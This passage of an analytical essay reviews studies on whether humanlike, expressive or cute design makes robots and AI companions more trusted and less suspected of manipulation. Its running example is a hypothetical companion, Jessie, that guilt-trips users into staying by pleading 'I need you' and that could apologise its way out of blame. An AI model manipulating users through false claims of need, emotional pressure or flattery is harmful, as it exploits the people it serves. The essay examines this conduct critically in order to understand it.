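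This is closer to manipulation than a wrong turn in a corridor is, because the statement left people with false beliefs. It also fits the earlier point that people may rely on a robot without trusting it. They may dislike or distrust its looks and still believe what it tells them. But the misleading statement was written, and readers may have paid little attention to its supposed author. People can also remember false details as true without considering where they came from. A companion's face would be harder to ignore, because the user would see it while the companion spoke.

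### A robot at the dormitory door

In all these experiments, participants knew they were taking part in research, so they may have trusted the researchers rather than the machine. Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, avoided much of this problem by placing a robot at the locked entrances of two Harvard dormitories. Passers-by had no contact with the researchers until afterwards. A hidden operator controlled the robot, a small wheeled TurtleBot, which asked in a synthetic voice, "Would you let me in?" Signs at the entrances discouraged residents from letting others in behind them, and less than a week before the study, students had received an email about thieves who got in this way.

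Three of the 16 people who met the robot alone let it in, but 10 of 14 groups did. The researchers then disguised it as a delivery robot from an invented company, Robot Grub, with a branded box of cookies and an extra line, "I am making a delivery." This time, 16 of 21 people who met it alone let it in.

The lone passers-by who refused the plain robot count against the claim that people trust machines regardless of how they look. Many said they couldn't work out what it was for. The disguise gave it an apparent purpose without making it more humanlike. That was still a change of persona, so the claim should allow that a believable role can add a great deal of trust, even if a humanlike face may add little. A companion that presents itself as a therapist or a life coach might gain more credibility from that role than from its face, although Booth and colleagues did not test this. They used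 only one model of robot and expected its appearance to be a major factor. They also changed the box, the branding and the script together, so it is impossible to tell which persuaded people.

In 15 of the 72 encounters, someone mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those they helped it anyway. The researchers say these people did not seem to be joking, and suggest they may have assumed someone else would deal with the threat. If so, they noticed a risk and failed to act on it, and making the danger more obvious might not have helped. But many may have thought of a bomb only when an interviewer asked about their concerns, by which time the robot was already inside.

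This weakness may not be specific to machines. People often hold doors open for strangers, and Booth and colleagues cite a US report in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. The plain robot succeeded much less often than those agents when it approached people who were alone.

### How trust grows with use

Someone who has chatted with a companion every evening for a year has far more experience with it than anyone in these experiments had with a robot. Ullrich and colleagues studied how trust changes with experience by asking 110 people to imagine leaving their cat at home with a feeding robot while they went on a 28-day safari. The cat could survive two and a half days without food. Each day, participants chose between a trip into the jungle, which came with pictures and interesting facts, and a dull drive to a village where they could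 check whether the cat had eaten.

The robot worked perfectly for three weeks. Average trust rose from 5.0 to 7.8 on a scale from 0 to 10, while checks fell from 3.2 to 2.3 a week. In the fourth week, the robot failed three days in a row, and 58% of participants lost their cat.

Before the trip, participants had read good or bad reviews of the robot and watched a video in which it either worked or failed. People who saw it fail initially trusted it much less than those who saw it work (3.5 against 6.5). After one week of successful feeding, the two groups' trust scores were closer, at 6.8 and 7.6, and the reviews no longer affected trust. Neither the reviews nor the video significantly affected how often people checked or how many cats died.

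Not all of this should be called overtrust. Three weeks without a fault is good evidence that a feeder works, and people who checked less often were partly learning from it. But they were wrong to ignore how much harm one failure could do. Ullrich and colleagues acknowledge that people might have acted differently with a real cat, and some participants may have been tired of watching a car journey.

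Companion users could learn to relax in the same way. Months of pleasant conversation are evidence that a companion is harmless, and a warning they read when they signed up may have as little lasting effect as the bad reviews did. The feeder never changed, but a companion's operator can alter the model or its instructions after the user has stopped checking, so past behavior is a poorer guide to future behavior. This would apply equally to text-only companions and those with faces, although a more appealing persona might keep users longer.

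### From wrong advice to emotional pressure

Most of this evidence concerns machines that were wrong or that asked for something improper. To recognize the problem, people had to notice a bad route or remember a security rule. When Jessie pleads with a user to stay, the user instead has to judge why the companion says it needs them. Automation bias has little to do with that, because users don't stay in the app out of a belief that Jessie knows whether they should leave. The bias would apply better if a companion told a user that their sister was a bad influence, since the user might then defer to its supposed insight into people.

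Appearance may matter more for social judgements than for classifying images. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people trust a machine when its features seem to fit the task. A box with a camera looks well suited to classifying images, so a face adds little. A machine with facial expressions and eye contact may seem to have the abilities needed for negotiating or working out another person's intentions. On this account, the drone experiment tested humanlike design on a task where it had little chance to increase trust, and such design would have the greatest chance in a companion app.

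The range of designs was also narrow. People rated the humanoid only 0.3 points more humanlike than the machine with the text box (see table). An experiment that barely varies how human a robot seems can't rule out a large effect from a larger difference. *The Impact of Anthropomorphism on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Krishnamurthy, 2021) reports that humanlikeness significantly influenced trust at extreme levels. *Physical anthropomorphism (but not gender presentation) influences trust in household robots* (Holbrook, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2025) found that a robot's humanlike form affected whether people trusted it with things such as passwords, pets and children. Companion users often confide in a chatbot, so trust with private information is closer to their situation than trust in a drone adviser.

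Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, from the same group, also disagreed with the view more directly in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (2023), writing that people tend to follow robots towards danger particularly when the robots look human. They gave no figures, and each of the two evacuation experiments they cited, in the hallway and on screen, used a single robot design. But they also described a virtual-reality experiment that could test the claim. A robot shows participants around a campus building until a gunman attacks, then tells them to hide and finally leads them past nearby exits towards the shooting. Some participants have a humanoid guide and others a less humanlike one. In a comparison condition, the robot shuts down and gives no advice.

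A UC Merced profile of Holbrook reports that his team found people significantly more likely to follow humanoid robots. That would be hard to reconcile with the claim that a machine's shape hardly matters, at least when people are frightened and have to act quickly. But it wouldn't show whether the people who followed a humanoid missed that its advice was bad or noticed and followed it anyway.

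## The case that humanlike cues can make people more suspicious

People who treat a machine as a person may distrust it, although the view that humanlike design lowers people's guard assumes they will trust it. People resent rudeness, wonder about one another's motives and look for signs of dishonesty in faces. If they bring those habits to machines, a companion that looks and acts like a person gives them more to be suspicious of than a plain program does. A user might ignore an odd line of text but take offence when an animated character says it.

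Suspicion prompted by humanlike cues helps users notice manipulation only if they direct it mainly at manipulative conduct. Otherwise they become more likely to judge any conduct manipulative (a change in response bias) without getting better at telling manipulative conduct from honest conduct (sensitivity).

### Unease at near-human machines

In 1970, the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, until the robots look almost human. Liking then gives way to unease, and it recovers only once a robot is nearly indistinguishable from a person. Mori called this dip the uncanny valley. He based the idea on his own experience and conjecture.

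In *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, Mara, Appel and Gnambs pooled 49 studies in which 3,556 people rated robots for human likeness and likeability on the same questionnaire. Liking rose with human likeness and levelled off about three-quarters of the way up the scale. They found no drop after that, but they had little data to test for one, because the median score for human likeness was 2.6 out of 5 and almost none exceeded 3.5. Nao, iCub and Pepper, all plainly robots, accounted for nearly half the ratings. Experiments with such robots, including iCub's egg hunt, are therefore weak evidence of how people would react to a nearly photorealistic avatar.

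People can also like a robot without trusting it. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of the uncanny valley and trust, or related outcomes such as perceived competence. Of the 41 that tested for a link, 17 reported a direct effect, 24 an effect that was indirect or depended on other factors, and 10 no effect (some studies count twice). About four-fifths of the 53 used pictures, videos or other material instead of a live encounter with an agent, and none measured trust by what people did in such an encounter.

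In the strongest study in the review, Mathur and Reichling showed people only a robot's face and asked how much of $100 in virtual money they would entrust to it. People entrusted less to robots whose faces fell in the uncanny valley. Their wariness came from discomfort rather than from detecting dishonesty, since nothing in the study suggests that the eerie robots were less honest than the others.

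The discomfort may not last, either. Alipour and colleagues describe an experiment by Paetzel and Castellano in which 48 people met a robot with a deliberately unsettling face. Their unease fell significantly after the robot introduced itself in a two-minute recording. In another experiment, 441 people consulted a virtual doctor. Beforehand, they rated a 3D-animated version as eerier than a cartoon or a real person. A friendly, empathetic manner significantly affected whether they intended to follow the doctor's advice, but eeriness did not. The experiment was too small to rule out that the doctor's looks had an effect, but it suggests that a warm persona could make up for an eerie face.

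Not everyone feels this unease. When 255 people rated robot faces, young and middle-aged adults trusted the nearly human ones less, but those aged 60 and over trusted robots more the more human they looked. A companion's maker can also avoid the uncanny valley by using a cartoon character. Unease therefore does not reliably protect users, and it depends on how a companion looks, regardless of what the companion urges them to do.

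### Bad manners from an expressive robot

Users' suspicion is more useful when the companion's conduct triggers it. People tend to excuse a malfunctioning machine but blame a rude or careless person, so they might be less forgiving of the same fault in a machine that behaves like a person.

Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) tested this with Pepper, a humanoid robot, in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes the procedure. Fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with the robot, which a hidden operator controlled from a script. For half of them, Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said "uh-huh" while listening. For the other half, it spoke the same scripted lines but stayed motionless and gave none of these signals.

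Each man had three interactions with Pepper, starting with four minutes of small talk. In one of the two tasks that followed, he chose the most useful item to have on a desert island, and Pepper argued for a different one. In the other, he ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's critique and could revise his ranking. Pepper behaved well in the first two interactions, but in the third it made irrelevant remarks, gave illogical reasons, interrupted and asked the men to repeat themselves.

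Once the errors began, Pepper's influence on the men's choices fell by more than half. Reported trust fell sharply for both versions of the robot, but the loss of trust affected the men's decisions only when the robot was expressive. When the expressive robot made errors, the men also showed more activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex that people use to reason about other minds. The researchers infer that the men took its errors as breaches of social norms, and say in a Robohub article that the same error looks mechanical when a motionless robot makes it.

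Their hormone measurements are harder to interpret. Oxytocin, usually associated with bonding, rose when either robot made errors, and its link with lower trust was stronger for the expressive one. Topoglu and colleagues suggest that the rise reflects vigilance. But oxytocin also rises with stress, as *Touching the social robot PARO reduces pain perception and salivary oxytocin levels* notes, and talking to a robot that keeps interrupting is presumably stressful. The sequence Topoglu and colleagues propose, from brain activity to oxytocin to lower trust to less influence, comes from exploratory analyses.

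In *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (2026), Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, from the same team, describe the result as growing suspicion of a robot that makes errors, especially an expressive one. The suspicion was partly accurate, because the robot's reasoning had become worse and the men were right to give it less weight. But the interruptions and illogical arguments were hard to miss. The experiment mainly shows how people respond to obvious faults, which manipulation needn't involve. Jessie's plea is fluent, relevant and well timed. An expressive body might therefore make users judge a clumsy companion more harshly without helping them notice manipulation by a smooth one.

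In the doctoral thesis behind this work, *Multimodal neurocognitive and neurohormonal assessment of human behavior during naturalistic human-robot interactions*, Topoglu (2026) goes further and concludes that expressiveness makes a robot's errors "more perceptible". That would bear directly on noticing, but Topoglu infers it from brain activity, hormones and trust, none of which directly measures whether people spotted more errors.

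The thesis also reports an experiment in which people worked with a robot on four consecutive days. Those who began with a reliable robot had less prefrontal activity when they switched to an unreliable one. The robot's good early behaviour may have made them less watchful, like the people who checked the cat feeder less often. But Topoglu interprets prefrontal activity as a sign of engagement in teamwork and of watching for errors in social conversation. If the lower activity reflects less engagement, these people may have lost interest in a bad teammate.

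### Blame and forgiveness

People have also accused a robot of dishonesty. Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* describes an experiment in which 40 students went on a scavenger hunt and a humanoid robot, Robovie, gave a false count of what they had found, costing them a $20 prize. Most argued with the robot, some accused it of lying or cheating, and about 65% held it at least somewhat morally accountable.

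They were right to be suspicious, but they could compare the robot's count with their own, whereas a user has no similar way to check Jessie's claim to need them. This kind of blame doesn't require a humanlike body, since players in the rigged card game blamed two desk lamps.

Social norms also excuse some lies. *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (Brewer Gillham, 2024) reports a study in which people judged three scenarios involving deceptive robots. Participants accepted a lie that spared someone pain but not one about the robot's own capabilities. If "I need you" falsely implies that Jessie can feel need, it is the kind of lie they rejected. However, users who believe that Jessie has feelings won't see a lie to object to. The study measured how people judge deception they know about, not whether they would discover it.

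Even when people notice a fault, they may forgive a humanlike machine more easily. The University of Michigan's *Robots who goof* reports that when a robot that had made errors looked more humanlike, its explanations did more to restore belief in its integrity, and its apologies, denials and explanations did more to restore belief in its goodwill. A companion that upset a user with a guilt trip could apologise and say it had only been afraid of losing them, and a humanlike persona might make that apology more effective.

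An earlier experiment led by Ewart de Visser, who also worked on the Pepper study, found that people were slower to lose trust in humanlike agents that made errors. The Pepper study, by contrast, found that expressiveness made errors more damaging. The results may be compatible because Pepper was rude as well as wrong, and people may excuse a humanlike agent's wrong answer more readily than its rudeness. If so, whether people became suspicious of manipulation would depend on whether it offended them. Coercive farewells can make people angry, but flattery is pleasant and would be less likely to offend them.

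### What a body gives away

Face-to-face conversation gives people information that text leaves out. In two experiments published in 2012, researchers tested whether people can use that information to judge how far to trust a stranger.

One experiment put 86 students into pairs of strangers. Some pairs talked face to face for five minutes, while others used instant messages without emoticons. Each student then received four tokens, worth $1 each if kept and $2 each to the partner if given away. If both gave everything, each earned $8, but someone who kept everything while the partner gave everything earned $12. The students also predicted how many tokens their partners would give.

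Participants who had met in person predicted their partner's behaviour about 37% more accurately than those who had typed, but they were no more generous. This is the best evidence that suspicion based on humanlike cues can be accurate, because the researchers compared each prediction with what the partner actually did. However, the difference was only just statistically significant, and some of it may have come from tone of voice or from people saying more in five minutes than they could type.

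To find out what the students might have been picking up on, the researchers coded twelve kinds of movement in videos of the face-to-face conversations. Touching the hands, touching the face, crossing the arms and leaning away together predicted how selfish a person would be, but none of the four did so alone. The researchers had chosen this combination partly by looking at the results, so they needed a second experiment to check whether it affected people's judgements.

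People can't easily make these movements on cue without changing their other movements, so the researchers used Nexi, a humanoid robot with an expressive face and movable arms. Sixty-four people talked to it for ten minutes. One hidden operator supplied its voice without knowing which gestures it was making, while another controlled its body. Nexi made the four movements with 31 participants and different gestures with the other 33.

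The four movements made people trust Nexi less, and those who trusted it less expected fewer tokens from it and gave it fewer. The movements did not make people like Nexi any less, so they seem to have affected trust specifically.

Among the students, suspicion was informative because those who made the movements tended to choose selfishly. An animator designed the same movements for Nexi, and the assigned experimental condition determined whether the robot made them. The movements therefore did not indicate any plan by Nexi to keep its tokens, yet people responded to them much as they would have with a human partner. The experiment shows that a robot's movements can arouse suspicion, but not that people can read a robot's intentions.

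This is useful to a companion's maker. People often fidget or lean away without realising it, so these movements can reveal something they would rather hide. An avatar does only what its software makes it do, so a designer can remove the crossed arms and add nods, smiles and a forward lean. Tears usually persuade people partly because they are hard to fake, but Vătu (2026), in *Humanoid robots are getting even creepier (this one can cry on command)*, describes a humanoid robot that can cry during an emotional conversation.

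If an animated Jessie looked equally sincere in every turn, users who relied on its expression to spot manipulation would do no better than chance. If it looked most sincere when pleading with them to stay, they would do worse than chance, flagging harmless turns more often than manipulative ones. They might also feel more confident than users of a text-only companion, because they had seen nothing wrong in Jessie's face.

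An avatar's movements could give away manipulation only if they depended on the system's objective and users knew how to interpret them. Habits learned from reading people might not help. Even when people interacted with each other, the 2012 experiments tested predictions of generosity, not lie detection. The researchers stopped participants from discussing the game so that no one could deceive a partner about it.

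### Seeing feelings in a chatbot

A chatbot without a body can still seem to have feelings. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) found that people who attributed more feeling to a chatbot followed its advice less often. This is evidence against the idea that seeing a mind in a machine lowers people's guard.

In one study, 410 American adults answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw advice supposedly from ChatGPT and could change their answer. The advice actually came from earlier participants' answers. Participants also rated how capable ChatGPT was of ten mental states related to intelligence, such as planning and memory, and ten related to feeling, such as happiness and fear.

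When the advice disagreed with them, participants changed their answers 58% of the time. Those who thought ChatGPT more intelligent changed their answers more often. Among people who rated its intelligence the same, those who credited it with more feeling changed their answers slightly less often. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an emotional AI as volatile or biased, and so as a poor source of facts.

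Participants who considered ChatGPT more conscious reported trusting it more in general, although they were no more likely to take its advice. A survey alone would have suggested that seeing a mind in the chatbot made people rely on it more.

Participants who saw more feeling in ChatGPT were more cautious about its advice, but they don't appear to have been better at telling good advice from bad. The advice was right about 62% of the time, almost exactly as often as the participants' own first answers, and people who received more accurate advice did not follow it more. Overall, participants were no more accurate after changing their answers. The study is also correlational. It did not vary how much feeling ChatGPT displayed, and the people who saw feeling in it may have differed from the others in other ways.

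Frequent users of social AI such as Replika thought ChatGPT was more conscious than other participants did, but they took its advice less often. So people who use companion apps aren't necessarily more credulous about chatbots in general. However, ChatGPT was not their companion, and its supposed feelings were irrelevant to the factual questions it advised on, such as whether Colombia has more people than Germany. When Jessie begs a user to stay, its supposed feelings are the only reason it gives, so a user who believes in them has more reason to comply.

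## Does humanlike design raise trust, and does that trust change behaviour?

Of the three views, one predicts that humanlike design will raise trust, another that it will make little difference, and the third that it will sometimes reduce trust. Each has some support from individual experiments. Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, give a better idea of how large the effects usually are.

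### Pooled studies of robots

*A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, 2021) combined 187 effects from 78 studies with about 6,000 participants. Humanlike design raised trust (d = 0.73).

The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. Suppose we pick at random one person who met the more humanlike robot and one who met the less humanlike one. With a d of 0.73, the first person would trust their robot more about 70% of the time, compared with 50% if the design made no difference. The 95% interval for d ran from 0.22 to 1.24, which corresponds to 56% to 81%. So humanlike design probably raises trust in robots, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

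The effect on behaviour was less than half as large (d = 0.32, or about 59%). This fits the earlier evidence that people can distrust a robot and still do what it asks. A machine's design may affect people's feelings about it much more than their behaviour.

Results also varied widely between studies. An estimated 88% of that variation (I² = 88%) came from real differences between the studies, such as their robots or tasks, rather than from chance. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular product, since a given companion's face might raise trust a great deal or not at all.

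Roesler and colleagues left out studies aimed at the uncanny valley, so their average may overstate what a nearly photorealistic avatar would gain.

They sorted humanlike features into movement, communication, appearance and framing. Framing covers what people learn about a robot beforehand, such as its name or backstory. A text-only companion can use communication and framing as fully as an animated one. How much an avatar adds therefore depends on how much appearance and movement contribute.

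### Which cues raise trust

Xu, Chen and You (2023), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot*, compared these contributions by pooling 44 results on trust from 4,147 participants. They counted chatbots and voice assistants as social robots, but their search ended in May 2020, before the current generation of chatbots.

Overall, humanlike cues had a small effect on trust, with a correlation (r) of 0.14 to 0.17. That is equivalent to a d of roughly 0.28 to 0.35, less than half of Roesler and colleagues' estimate but within their interval. Xu and colleagues give a range because some studies reported only that a result was not significant. They counted those results as zero for the lower figure and left them out for the higher one.

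| Cue | Example of a comparison | Number of results | Correlation with trust (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Humanlike or machinelike body | 13 | 0.10 to 0.12 |
| Voice | Human or synthetic voice | 8 | 0.13 |
| Face | With or without eye gaze | 6 | 0.17 to 0.28 |
| Language | Warm or neutral wording | 7 | 0.22 |
| Movement | Smooth or uneven motion | 8 | 0.20 to 0.31 |

Appearance had the weakest effect, and its confidence interval included zero. Xu and colleagues suggest several reasons. One is that people may see a machinelike device as objective and reliable, which would offset any trust a device gains by looking human.

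The result for language calls for some caution because one of the larger effects in that group came from comparing a Pepper robot that made errors with one that made none. People had good reason to trust the error-free robot more, so the effect reflects competence rather than humanlike wording.

Humanlike cues also raised trust more when the robot was physically present, but whether it had a body, real or virtual, made no significant difference. Earlier experiments on requests from robots in the same room suggested the same.

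These figures cover only what people said about their trust. Xu and colleagues excluded five papers because they measured behaviour, such as how people divided resources with a robot, so their analysis doesn't show whether the small increase in trust changed what anyone did.

### Pictures of robots and robots in the room

Many experiments on robots use photographs or videos, which are cheaper than real robots and can be shown to more people. *Embodiment Matters in Social HRI Research* (Roesler et al., 2022) found that these experiments may overstate the effect of humanlike design on attitudes and understate its effect on behaviour.

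This could explain part of the gap between the effects on trust and behaviour. If pictures inflate the effect on trust and shrink the effect on behaviour, the two effects would be closer in size among people who deal with actual robots. It would then be wrong to assume that the extra trust is mostly harmless because it seldom affects behaviour.

Companion apps differ because the avatar on the screen is the product itself, not a picture of it. For these apps, it matters more whether participants talk to the system or only watch it. Someone watching a video of another person's conversation has no reason to be polite to the machine and risks nothing by trusting it.

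### Separating the body from the voice

In *Talking body*, Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues (2024) varied a machine's body and voice separately. About 785 people each watched a three-minute video in which a woman planned a holiday with an assistant called Otto. Otto was either a tabletop speaker with pulsing lights or a humanoid robot whose eyes and mouth lit up. It spoke with a basic computer voice, a more advanced AI-generated voice, a recorded human voice or a human voice edited to sound robotic. The researchers dropped the edited voice from their main analysis because viewers found it unpleasant.

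Participants answered two sets of questions about their trust in Otto, one designed to measure trust in people (competence, benevolence and integrity) and the other trust in technology (functionality, helpfulness and reliability). Neither the body nor the voice had a significant effect on either kind of trust. The effect of voice on trust in Otto as a technology came closest, just missing the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051).

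Both features did affect how humanlike Otto seemed. The AI-generated and human voices made it seem more humanlike than the basic computer voice. But people rated the speaker as slightly more humanlike than the robot, so giving a machine a head and a face does not always make it seem more human. Similarly, in *Anthropomorphism of Robots* (Crowell, 2019), 99 students watched a video of either the humanoid robot Nao or a taller, plainly mechanical robot, and they attributed more humanlike traits to the mechanical one. Crowell suggests that Nao's small size may have made it look like a toy.

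Haresamudram and colleagues' result on trust is less conclusive than it looks. Otto completed every booking without a mistake, and median trust was 6 out of 7 in most conditions, which left little room for a better voice or body to raise it. The researchers wanted Otto to succeed so that errors would not affect trust. But a flawless assistant gives people no reason to be wary, so the experiment can't show whether a humanlike one would make them less wary.

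### A more humanlike chatbot in six countries

The experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues most closely resembles using a companion app, because its participants talked to a chatbot themselves. It had two parts, with 3,500 people across ten countries.

In the first part, 1,100 people chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o in their own language for at least four minutes about everyday subjects such as food. They knew it was an AI. Afterwards, about 68% rated it as somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75% rated it as conscious to some degree. But when people explained in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. They talked about how well the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). The rating scale may have prompted people to call the chatbot conscious when they would not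 otherwise have thought about it.

The researchers used those answers to design the second part, which had 2,400 participants, 400 each from Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. The researchers varied two groups of the chatbot's features independently, producing four versions.

| Group of features | Less humanlike version | More humanlike version |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Robot emoji, neutral tone, fast and regular replies | Human emoji, a local name such as Alex, informal tone, replies of varying speed and length |
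| Sociability | Factual and focused on the task | Warm and empathetic, asks follow-up questions, adapts to the user's style |

Changing the design alone raised ratings of humanlikeness by 0.20 points on a five-point scale, and changing sociability alone raised them by 0.18. Changing both raised them by 0.39, almost exactly the sum, so the effect of each doesn't seem to have depended on the other. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues describe the increase as reliable across all the countries they sampled, but when both were changed, ratings rose significantly only in Brazil, Germany and the United States.

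The researchers measured trust by what people did in a game with real money. Each participant received 100 points, which they could exchange for a bonus, and chose how many to send to the chatbot. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the chatbot then decided how many to give back. Someone who trusted it completely would send all 100 points and hope for a share of the resulting 300.

People sent the most humanlike version almost the same amount as the least humanlike one (d = 0.002), and self-reported trust did not rise significantly either. The researchers also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out effects above a chosen size. It ruled out differences of 0.2 standard deviations or more in the amount sent. This is much stronger evidence that humanlike cues had little effect than Haresamudram and colleagues' failure to find an effect, since a study can miss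 a difference simply because it is too small.

The humanlike version did change one kind of behaviour, since people sent it more messages (d = 0.25). Part of that increase probably came from the conversation itself. The chatbot wrote more, which may have encouraged people to write more, and the sociable version asked questions that people presumably answered. But a companion's maker may not care why people send more messages, and warm design might keep them talking for longer without raising their trust in the product.

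The game has a weakness as a test of trust in companions. The researchers told participants that the chatbot would try to maximise its own points, which in effect warned them that its interests were opposed to theirs. A friendly manner may do little to raise trust after such a warning, which companion apps don't usually give. The researchers also instructed the chatbot not to deceive people. In the first part, that meant it could not claim to have a body or emotions, which would rule out a line like Jessie's "I need you".

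There are other reasons for caution. The conversations were short, text-only and about harmless subjects, and people may respond differently when they are lonely or in distress. Because of an upload error, the researchers never formally registered their analysis plan for the second part. They all worked at Google Research at the time, and Google sells conversational AI, although they say the company had no role in the design or analysis.

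### Differences between countries

In Brazil, humanlike features made people more willing to use the chatbot again, more likely to see it as a friend and, by their own account, more trusting of it. In Japan, all three fell among people who talked to the version with a humanlike design but a factual manner.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users may be more alert to inauthenticity and may have found the humanlike cues performative or even manipulative. This explanation is consistent with the design of the version that put people off, which combined a human name and casual tone with little warmth, and it would support the view that humanlike cues can arouse suspicion. But the study did not ask participants whether they felt manipulated.

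The differences may also be partly due to chance. Each version had only about 100 users per country, enough to detect fairly large effects (d = 0.40) but not small ones. The researchers also made 108 comparisons, testing three humanlike versions against the plain one on six outcomes in six countries. Even if the features had no effect, about five of those comparisons would probably be statistically significant at the usual threshold. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call this analysis exploratory and warn against drawing firm conclusions about any one country.

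*Bridging the trust gap*, a meta-analysis of chatbot adoption, doesn't fit the result from Japan well. It found that anthropomorphism influenced trust more in Eastern cultures and less in more individualistic countries. Both findings could be right, since "Eastern" covers many countries and seeing a chatbot as human is different from meeting one designed to look human. For now, the evidence that reactions vary between people is stronger than the evidence that nationality predicts them.

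### Why a chatbot can seem more human without gaining trust

In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' experiment, the humanlike features did not change how competent or intelligent the chatbot seemed, which the researchers think is why trust stayed the same. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation more directly in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* by varying warmth and competence separately.

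In one study, 115 people, mostly students, each completed 18 short interactions with a chatbot about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. For about half of them, the chatbot's warmth and competence varied between minimal, medium and maximal. Warmth made the chatbot seem more human, but competence had no significant effect on how human it seemed. Trust depended mainly on competence. Going from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, while the same change in warmth raised it by 0.6.

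The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a chatbot told to be barely competent may have been much further from normal than one told to be cold. Still, the result is consistent with the earlier finding that only trust in a conversational AI's competence predicted whether people relied on it. It also fits the evacuation simulation, in which a robot gained followers by claiming to know the closest exit.

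For the other participants, Kadambi and colleagues varied the chatbot's cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling). Both made the chatbot seem more human, but only cognitive empathy raised trust. Jessie's plea expresses a feeling but shows no particular understanding of the user, so on this evidence it might make Jessie seem more human but not more trustworthy. A companion that remembered why a user was upset and described the problem accurately would be more likely to gain trust, and it could do so in plain text.

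Warmth might still affect trust indirectly. Huo, Li and Lin (2026), in *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust*, showed 536 people in China a video of sleep advice from a presenter labelled as AI-generated. A more realistic presenter with more gestures and friendlier language gave viewers a stronger sense that someone was there. Viewers who felt this more strongly also found the presenter more credible, and those who found it more credible trusted the advice more. Once the researchers accounted for viewers' sense of presence and the presenter's credibility, the design had no significant further effect on trust.

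That pattern fits the idea that humanlike design makes people less wary by making a machine feel like company. But viewers answered all the questions at the same time, so the order of the steps is an assumption. People who already trusted the advice may have rated the presenter more favourably on everything else. The two videos also differed in length, appearance, gestures and wording, so it is unclear what caused the result.

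Another reason humanlike features add little trust may be that people already trust a machine about as much as a human who performs equally well. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) pooled 146 studies that compared human and artificial partners with equal performance. Trust in the two was generally similar, although the results for self-reported trust varied widely.

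Zhou and colleagues also found that people behaved less generously towards artificial partners and felt less moral concern for them. Part of the case that humanlike personas lower people's guard is that users hesitate to suspect a companion because they would feel cruel if they were wrong. The finding counts against this part. Users may well worry about being cruel to a companion, but apparently less than they would with a human friend.

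### From trust to noticing manipulation

This evidence best fits the view that people's reliance on machines has little to do with how human the machines look. Competence affects trust much more than appearance does, and in the largest chatbot experiment, humanlike features made no difference to trust in a game with real stakes. The pooled studies of robots do show some increase in reported trust, so appearance matters somewhat, particularly for robots that share a room with the user.

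None of these studies measured whether people could detect manipulation. Otto booked a holiday and GPT-4o talked about food, but no participant had to tell honest remarks from manipulative ones.

We can, however, estimate roughly how much the extra trust might reduce awareness of manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found a correlation of −0.33 between trust in AI and awareness of dark patterns. If this correlation arose entirely because trust makes people less aware, an assumption that favours the view that humanlike design makes people less wary, raising trust by one standard deviation would lower awareness by about a third of a standard deviation. Using Roesler and colleagues' estimate of 0.73 for the effect of humanlike design on trust, awareness would fall by about a quarter of a standard deviation. It would fall by about a tenth using Xu and colleagues' estimate, and by almost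 nothing using the trust game's result.

These figures cover only the part of the effect that works through trust. A face that made Jessie's plea look sincere could keep users from noticing the tactic without raising their trust, and even a perfect measure of trust would not capture this effect.

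## Does cuteness hide risks from adults and children?

A cute companion could keep people from noticing manipulation even if they trust it no more than a plain one. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that adults want to care for anything with baby schema, a set of features that includes a large head, big eyes, a protruding forehead, chubby cheeks and short, thick limbs. Puppies, teddy bears and cars with eye-like headlights all have some of these features.

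### What baby schema signals

Perugia, Ankersmit and colleagues (2026), in *The 'Aww' Factor*, had people rate pictures of 251 robots. One group of 156 rated how cute each robot was, and another group of 152 rated how much they would like to take care of it, help it or protect it. The higher a robot's average cuteness rating, the more people wanted to look after it (r = 0.77). Cuteness was not significantly related to how humanlike a robot looked (r = −0.10), but robots that looked younger tended to be rated cuter (r = −0.64 between cuteness and apparent age). A designer can therefore make a companion cuter without making it more humanlike, and findings about humanlike faces don't necessarily apply to cute ones.

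People also seem to infer little about a robot's competence from its cuteness. Perugia and colleagues describe experiments by Guo and colleagues in which people were more willing to interact with cute service robots for entertainment or friendly conversation, but not for financial advice or car repairs. Results on trust are mixed. In two studies, people rated robots with more baby schema as more trustworthy, but in a third, they found such robots less intimidating and more approachable but no more trustworthy.

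Since trust in a chatbot depends mostly on its competence, a cute companion may have little advantage when it gives advice. Cuteness matters more when a companion pleads for care, as Jessie does. If a small robot with big eyes says "I need you", its body makes the claim more believable. Users might also hesitate to accuse something that looks like an infant of manipulation.

However, Nittono and colleagues found that people who had looked at cute pictures were more careful, and so more successful, in tasks that required focused attention. Users might also pay closer attention to a cute companion. But questioning a companion's motives is quite different from doing a fiddly task carefully, so I would not expect much of this effect to carry over.

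### The argument that cuteness is a dark pattern

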